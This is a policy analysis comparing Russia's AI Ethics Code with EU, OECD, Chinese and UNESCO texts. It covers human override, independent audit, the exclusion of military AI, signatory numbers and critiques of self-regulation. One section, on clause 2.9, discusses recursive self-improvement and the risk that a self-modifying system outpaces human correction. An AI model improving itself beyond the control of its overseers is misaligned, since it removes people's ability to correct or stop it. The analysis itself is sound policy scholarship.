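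If a delivery robot fails to recognise pedestrians at night, clause 2.4 does not apply, because nobody built the robot to injure people. If its developer trained it only on daytime images, the failure was foreseeable and clause 2.3 applies. If nobody could have expected the cause of the failure, neither clause applies, although under clause 2.1, AI actors should consider possible risks as well as known ones.

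The Code has no clause that simply requires a system to work reliably. Clause 2.7 covers protection from outside interference. The other four texts also address harm that developers did not intend. The EU requirement of technical robustness covers attacks, accuracy, reliability and a fallback plan, such as handing control to a human operator when something goes wrong. The OECD text calls for systems to function appropriately even under "foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". The Chinese Norms forbid the sale of products that fall below quality standards (Article 15) and tell users to avoid causing unintended damage (Article 19). UNESCO's text covers "unwanted harms" throughout a system's life.

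*Ethical issues in the use of artificial intelligence* (Zagaynov and Zagaynov, 2025) lists the five ethical norms in the Russian government's 2020 concept for regulating AI and robotics, including one against unlawful manipulation of human behaviour. The later Code has no clause on manipulation. Clause 1.2 protects free will and the ability to make decisions, but it rules out only systems that "purposefully" damage people's cognitive abilities. It would not rule out a video feed that weakens users' concentration as a side effect of keeping them watching.

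### Outside checks and human control

Clause 1.5 of the Russian Code encourages AI actors to assess risks and monitor them over the long term. It also provides for assessment by a neutral third party or an authorised official body, but only in "special" cases where the system has a critical application. The assessment must not harm the system's performance or information security, and it must protect the developer's intellectual property and trade secrets. The Russian verb (*приветствуется*) means only that such an assessment is welcome, which is weaker than the Code's usual "recommended". The English versions translate both verbs as "encouraged".

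The clause doesn't define a critical application or say who decides whether the conditions are met, so in practice the developer can decide. The EU Guidelines are firmer and say that systems affecting fundamental rights should be open to independent audit, although developers need not always publish their business secrets. UNESCO asks states to introduce ethical impact assessments and oversight. But the Code is more explicit than the OECD Principles, which call for "systematic" risk management without mentioning outside assessors. The Chinese Norms aim for "auditable" AI but don't mention independent auditors either.

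Under clause 3.1 of the Russian code, humans should supervise every AI system, to an extent that depends on its purpose. A person should be able to cancel or prevent the system's socially and legally significant decisions "where reasonably applicable". This qualification makes sense for a system that must act within milliseconds, such as emergency braking in a car. However, the clause gives no criteria for what is reasonable, so an operator could argue that human review is unreasonable because it costs too much.

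Clause 3.1 covers a system's decisions, while the OECD's 2024 provision on overriding, repairing or decommissioning covers the whole system. The OECD provision applies to "undesired behaviour" as well as undue harm, but only "as appropriate". Under clause 3.1, a bank could reverse one unfair refusal and leave the model running. The OECD text would also require a way to take the model out of service.

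The Chinese Norms have the broadest wording. Article 3(4) gives humans the right, at any time, to withdraw from an interaction with AI and to stop the system itself. AGORA translates the second right as "suspend", while CSET uses "terminate", which sounds more permanent. The article doesn't specify which humans have the right, although a single passenger should not be able to shut down a metro's signalling system in the way that a customer can reasonably leave a chatbot. UNESCO's text is narrower and clearer about when a human must decide. Under it, a human should make the final determination if a decision may be irreversible or a matter of life and death.

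### Military systems

The Code covers only systems "used exclusively for civil (not military) purposes". Without that limit, clause 2.4 would rule out most AI weapons, since their purpose is to cause harm. Read literally, "exclusively" also leaves out dual-use technology, such as an image-recognition system that both a farm and an army use.

Savvina argues that codes which ignore war are detached from reality. Her example is SMASH, a fire-control system that Israel has used in Gaza. After an operator selects a target, the system tracks it and fires when a hit is most likely. She compares the Code with the EU Guidelines, the UNESCO Recommendation and the Asilomar Principles, from a 2017 conference in California. She concludes that only the Code mentions military use, which it excludes.

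She is right about the exclusion but wrong about two of the other documents. The Asilomar Principles call for avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, as Zagaynov and Zagaynov point out, and the EU Guidelines list such weapons among their critical concerns. The UNESCO text does not discuss weapons directly, but its rule against leaving life-and-death decisions to AI has no military exception. The OECD Principles and the Chinese Norms do not explicitly cover military AI, but they do not exclude it either. China addressed the subject in a separate paper in December 2021, according to its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance*.

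### Clause 2.9: self-improvement and strong AI

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves its own design or builds a better successor, and the improved system can then do the same. If each round is quick, people may have little time to notice and correct a dangerous change. Clause 2.9 of the Russian code is titled "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AISs" (AI systems), but its text is about universal, or "strong", AI and never mentions self-improvement. It encourages AI actors to cooperate in identifying how people might create strong AI and in preventing the threats it may pose, and it places the use of strong AI under state control.

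The first part is harder to understand in the AI Alliance's English text, where the phrase "identification and verification of methods" for creating strong AI could describe a research programme. In the Russian text, AI actors verify *information* about such methods, which is closer to monitoring. The international version includes the word "information" and replaces "strong" with "general".

None of the other four texts has a principle on this subject. The EU Guidelines come closest, with a short passage that recommends regularly assessing long-term concerns. A footnote mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence but adds that many people consider such ideas unrealistic. UNESCO's text warns that AI could in the long term challenge people's sense of their own agency. The OECD's definition of an AI system allows for systems that adapt after deployment, and its provision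 on overriding and decommissioning would apply to a system that changed itself for the worse. The Chinese Norms require AI to remain "always under meaningful human control". These general rules cover some of the same danger, but only the Code singles out strong AI and calls for the state to control it.

The clause does not clearly define its main terms. The Code takes its definitions from laws and planning documents, and the 2019 AI strategy describes strong AI as able to solve varied tasks, think, interact and adapt as a human does. That description includes no test for whether a system qualifies. A broad reading would include current chatbots, which handle many kinds of task, but a narrow one could exclude every existing system. A specialised program that rewrites its own code would match the clause's title but might not count as strong AI.

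"Control of the state" is just as unclear. It could mean a licence, an inspection, state ownership or the power to switch a system off, and the clause names no agency to exercise it. The international version does not specify which state should have control when developers and users are in different countries. Both versions apply state control only to the *use* of strong AI. A system could begin to improve itself during training or testing, when the clause provides only for voluntary cooperation.

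## How the Code is applied and how analysts read it

An organisation joins the Code by applying to a central commission, which keeps a public register of signatories. The AI Alliance runs the commission's secretariat. The AI Alliance text encourages each new signatory to name an AI ethics officer, on joining if possible and otherwise within two months. The officer is responsible for implementing the Code and is the organisation's contact for ethical questions about AI. Signatories can also set up internal ethics commissions for difficult cases.

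The Code contains no sanctions, doesn't require signatories to report on what they have done, and has no procedure for suspending or expelling those that ignore it. The only material incentive is in clause 2.1 of Section 2, which allows others to take membership and compliance into account when they provide "support measures" or deal with a signatory. A ministry could presumably favour signatories when it awards grants, but the clause names no programme. Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025) write in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* that joining can bring benefits if the state makes it a precondition for support.

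### Guidance and supervision

On the day of the signing, Anna Serebryanikova, president of Russia's Big Data Association, told TASS (2021) that companies and the government now needed practical processes, because norms that nobody applies would hardly improve anything. Ten months later, in TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*, Ludmila Bogatyreva, a department head at the consultancy Polylog, objected that much of the Code's wording was too loose to follow. She asked what "reasonably applicable" means in the clause on human supervision. Her question is fair, though in the English text the phrase seems to limit only the power to cancel a system's decisions, not supervision as a whole.

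The commission and its working groups have since written a good deal of guidance. Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025), a promotional article, lists declarations on generative AI, technology exports and general-purpose robots; guidelines on recommender systems and autonomous transport; and a separate code for healthcare. A 2024 white paper, with contributions from more than 90 experts, covers 42 ethical issues. This guidance partly answers Bogatyreva, but it is as voluntary as the Code.

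Guidance can also make a clause less strict. On the Code's website, *AI Ethics Code*, the commission says that telling people they are dealing with AI is desirable but should not always be required, since disclosure may sometimes be unjustified or the use of AI already obvious. The Bank of Russia, the country's central bank, is stricter. Its *Five principles for using AI* (2025) presents a separate advisory code for finance, under which clients should learn that they are interacting with AI and be able to refuse.

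Supervision has produced fewer visible results. Buryaga and colleagues write that the commission, established in 2022, monitors compliance. The website lists a working group that sets compliance criteria and assesses signatories against them. Its members include employees of Sberbank and the Skolkovo Foundation, two early signatories. Anyone can report unethical uses of AI through a form on the site, and the commission promises a reply. The site's news list covers more than twenty rounds of signing, several sets of recommendations and an awards gala, but no finding against a signatory. This may be because nobody has broken the Code, but outsiders cannot check.

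Andrey Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, chairs the commission. Its 23 listed members also include people from Yandex, the telecoms operators MTS and VimpelCom, several universities, the government's Analytical Center and the AI Alliance. None is listed as representing a consumer or human-rights organisation. The signatories therefore largely supervise themselves, which is normal for self-regulation but makes the commission's silence weak evidence of good conduct.

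### How many have signed

The day after the signing, the software association RUSSOFT expected at least a hundred companies to join by the end of the year (*Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics*, 2021). According to the Code's website, the total was only about 30 after a conference that November. It passed 200 in 2023 and 400 in mid-2024. DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024) reports that 423 organisations joined at a technology congress in September 2024, doubling the total to 820. By June 2025 there were over 900 signatories. That month, 33 organisations from 22 countries joined, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025). In April 2026 the website's counter showed 1,294.

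In April 2025 Buryaga and colleagues counted 406 signatories on the Code's website (335 businesses, 21 government agencies and 50 international parties), about half the 820 announced seven months earlier. They may have left out universities and other groups. The list may also not yet have included the 423 signatories from the mass signing, without whom the total would be 397, close to 406.

Joining at a congress along with hundreds of others takes an organisation little effort, so the number that have joined is a better measure of the Alliance's reach than of how those organisations behave. Officials have continued to cite the Code in speeches since the AI law of July 2026. The state broadcaster RT reported that, at a youth festival that September, Chernyshenko quoted the Code's principle that people remain responsible for decisions based on AI recommendations.

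### Follow-up in Europe, China and the international organisations

The checklist that accompanied the EU Guidelines is still voluntary, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 made several of the same requirements binding for high-risk systems, including human oversight and record-keeping. The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed its voluntary code on the transparency of AI-generated content by the end of July 2026. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with a legal duty. A company that breaches the Act's transparency rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whether or not it has signed.

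China has also moved to binding rules. Its legislature passed laws on data security and personal information in June and August 2021, before the Chinese Norms appeared in September. The Russian philosophers Mikhailovsky and Seredkina (2025) write in *Political Philosophy of Technology and Responsible Innovation in a Multipolar World* that by 2021 China had integrated provisions of the Norms into these laws, but more likely all three came out of the same policy. The binding rules aimed most directly at generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in China, and since September 2025 providers have had to label AI-generated content.

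The OECD and UNESCO mostly follow up with governments. The OECD's online policy navigator collects AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, partly through national contact points. One entry, the OECD's *Voluntary Code of Conduct for the Ethical and Responsible Use* (2025), describes a Ukrainian code that Ukraine's contact point submitted. UNESCO offers governments a readiness assessment, which is a long questionnaire on their laws, institutions and skills. It leads to a country report. Both rely on governments to cooperate, and neither carries a penalty.

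The OECD also hosts a reporting scheme for companies, under a G7 code of conduct rather than the OECD Principles. According to the Hiroshima AI Process' *News & Updates*, the scheme started in February 2025 and lets developers of advanced AI report voluntarily on how they apply that code. Of all these arrangements, the Russian commission could copy this one most easily. The Code already has a register and an ethics officer in each organisation, so an annual public report from each officer would take little extra work and let outsiders see what signing has changed.

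### A gift to the industry

For *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence*, Papyshev and Yarime (2022) interviewed 50 policymakers, company representatives and academics about how Russia came to regulate AI mainly through unenforceable principles. They found that large technology companies had strongly influenced this outcome because they saw an opportunity to avoid oversight by getting concrete measures removed from the policy.

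Papyshev and Yarime argue that the government was deliberately lifting regulatory barriers for local IT companies to help them withstand sanctions, believing that the public would benefit if local innovation came before consumer protection. They call this a regulatory gift, meaning a rule, or the absence of one, that a government designs to favour the industry it regulates. They warn that the gift can harm the public by allowing ethics washing, in which companies use ethical statements to look responsible while avoiding binding duties.

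Interviews are a sensible way to study motives, and the way the Code was written and is run fits the findings. The companies' association wrote the text and runs the secretariat, and a bank manager chairs the commission. The evidence for ethics washing is weaker. Papyshev and Yarime describe it as an opportunity that the system creates, but they don't show that companies have taken it.

The giver and receiver also partly overlap, because the Russian state owns just over half of Sberbank and Rosatom is a state corporation. The 2026 law's copyright exception and access to state data are generous to Russian developers, much as the gift reading would predict, but developers now have to meet binding conditions on ownership and values to get them.

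### Collaboration, and two tables made with chatbots

Mikhailovsky and Seredkina look at much the same group of participants and see cooperation. They are replying to a research group led by Gu Chao, a professor at Beijing University's School of Government, who presented a typology of "sovereign AI" at a workshop in May 2025. The group rated four powers on how far the state controls AI centrally and how far companies, researchers and public bodies work together. It called Russia's model "sovereignty-first", meaning that the state dominates, military and security uses come first, and the private sector mainly carries out state orders.

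Gu's group used Chinese chatbots to help prepare its typology. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina suspected bias in favour of China, so they had ChatGPT produce a second typology.

| | Beijing group: central control / collaboration | ChatGPT: central control / collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| China | High / high | Very high / moderate |
| Russia | High / low | Moderate / low |
| United States | Low / high | Low / high |
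| European Union | Low / high | Medium / active |

Neither table measures anything, because a chatbot's answer depends on its training data and the wording of the question, and two chatbots can repeat the same common opinion. The ratings are also inconsistent. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina describe central control in the EU as medium in their summary of the Beijing typology, but the table lists it as low.

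The second table supports their suspicion about China, whose rating for collaboration falls from high to moderate. But Russia's rating is low in both tables, even though they consider the American chatbot more neutral, so their case for a higher rating rests mostly on the Code. They point out that the Bank of Russia, HSE University, the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences, Sber, Yandex, and experts in law and information security contributed to it. They also argue that the ethics officers turned a one-off drafting exercise into a lasting network.

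This is a fair answer to the claim that Russian companies only carry out orders, but Mikhailovsky and Seredkina weaken it by conceding that Russian society takes almost no part in decisions about technology and that the Code's ethical provisions are largely declarative. The collaboration they describe is among officials, companies and academics, the same three groups that Papyshev and Yarime interviewed. This collaboration is compatible with a regulatory gift, because an industry that helps write its own rules is also collaborating with the government.

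They argue more broadly that Western ideas of responsible innovation assume a liberal democracy, with open deliberation among autonomous individuals, and that other societies may define responsibility differently. They want the Code to give more weight to the collective good, cultural identity and technological sovereignty, which would move it in the opposite direction from the international version.

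### One part of a hybrid system

Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, describe Russia's approach as a hybrid of law, ethics and technical standards. They treat the Code as a small part of this system and give it one short paragraph in a long article. All three work for Sberbank, a founder of the AI Alliance, and Neznamov chairs the commission. They are well informed, but they are assessing a system their employer helped build.

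Their examples show that Russia had binding rules for some uses of AI, as well as voluntary principles, well before 2026. Medical AI software must be registered with the state. Since 2023, owners of websites that use recommender systems have had to disclose this and publish an explanation of how the systems work. Russia also had 16 regulatory sandboxes, mostly in transport and health, in which companies test new technology under relaxed rules. A 2024 law requires participants to insure themselves against harm to people and property.

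Some of the examples also support the opposite reading. A sandbox is meant to lift rules, and participants can process anonymised personal data without consent. The technical measures include a plan for 131 standards and a certification scheme called Intellimetrics, but certification is voluntary. Neznamov and colleagues cite official surveys in which the share of AI developers who considered regulation a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. They take this as a good sign, but Papyshev and Yarime could use the same figures as evidence of a gift.

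The article predates the 2026 law, but that law covers only large models, so the statement that Russia has no general AI law needs only a small correction.

### Ethics as political control

Ben Dubow's commentary for the Moscow Times, *Russia-China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence For Dictators* (2023), is the harshest of these readings. In a speech in November 2023, Putin complained that Western language models reflect Western ethics and norms of behaviour to which Russia objects. He proposed to raise the matter during Russia's presidency of the BRICS group and called for an update of the Code. Dubow concludes that Putin will probably use "AI ethics" to promote standards that make AI reinforce authoritarian rule.

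Dubow expected Russia to depend on China for this, because Russia lacked the money, chips and specialists to lead. China already had detailed standards. Developers there had to test random samples of their training text and reject the data if more than 5% of the samples contained forbidden content. They also had to run thousands of test questions with banned keywords, and a chatbot could refuse no more than 5% of prompts on sensitive subjects. Dubow thought Russian models of the time would fail the last test.

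This overstates what the Code says. No clause specifies which political answers a model should give, and clause 1.4 lists political views among the grounds on which AI should not discriminate. Dubow bases his claim about what would come next on a speech.

Dubow's account has been more accurate as a forecast. The 2026 law's check on values and its allowance for Chinese components are close to what Dubow predicted. On 16 July 2026, Russia, China and 27 other countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The Russian government accepted the agreement in November, according to the state news agency Sputnik. The choice of Shanghai is consistent with Dubow's view of Russia as the junior partner. But the organisation's stated aims are wider access to AI and safe, ethical and trustworthy systems, so membership alone doesn't show that the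 organisation will serve censorship. Russia has also imposed its check on values by law, without rewriting the Code.

### Facts and values

The right documents would settle several of these disputes. Successive drafts of the Code and the 300 or so proposals would show whether companies got concrete duties removed. The rules of state grant programmes would show whether signing helps an organisation win funding. The working group's assessments, if it published them, would give some initial evidence of whether signatories comply. None of the analysts compared signatories with similar organisations that had not joined, so neither sceptics nor supporters have shown whether the Code affects conduct.

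Other disagreements would remain even with full disclosure. Papyshev and Yarime and the officials they describe could agree on every step of the drafting and still differ on whether a stronger domestic industry is worth weaker consumer protection. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina count a process as collaborative when institutions and experts take part, while a liberal critic would also want the people affected by the systems to have a say. Dubow and Putin agree that a language model reflects its makers' values but disagree about whether a government should be able to choose those values for its citizens.
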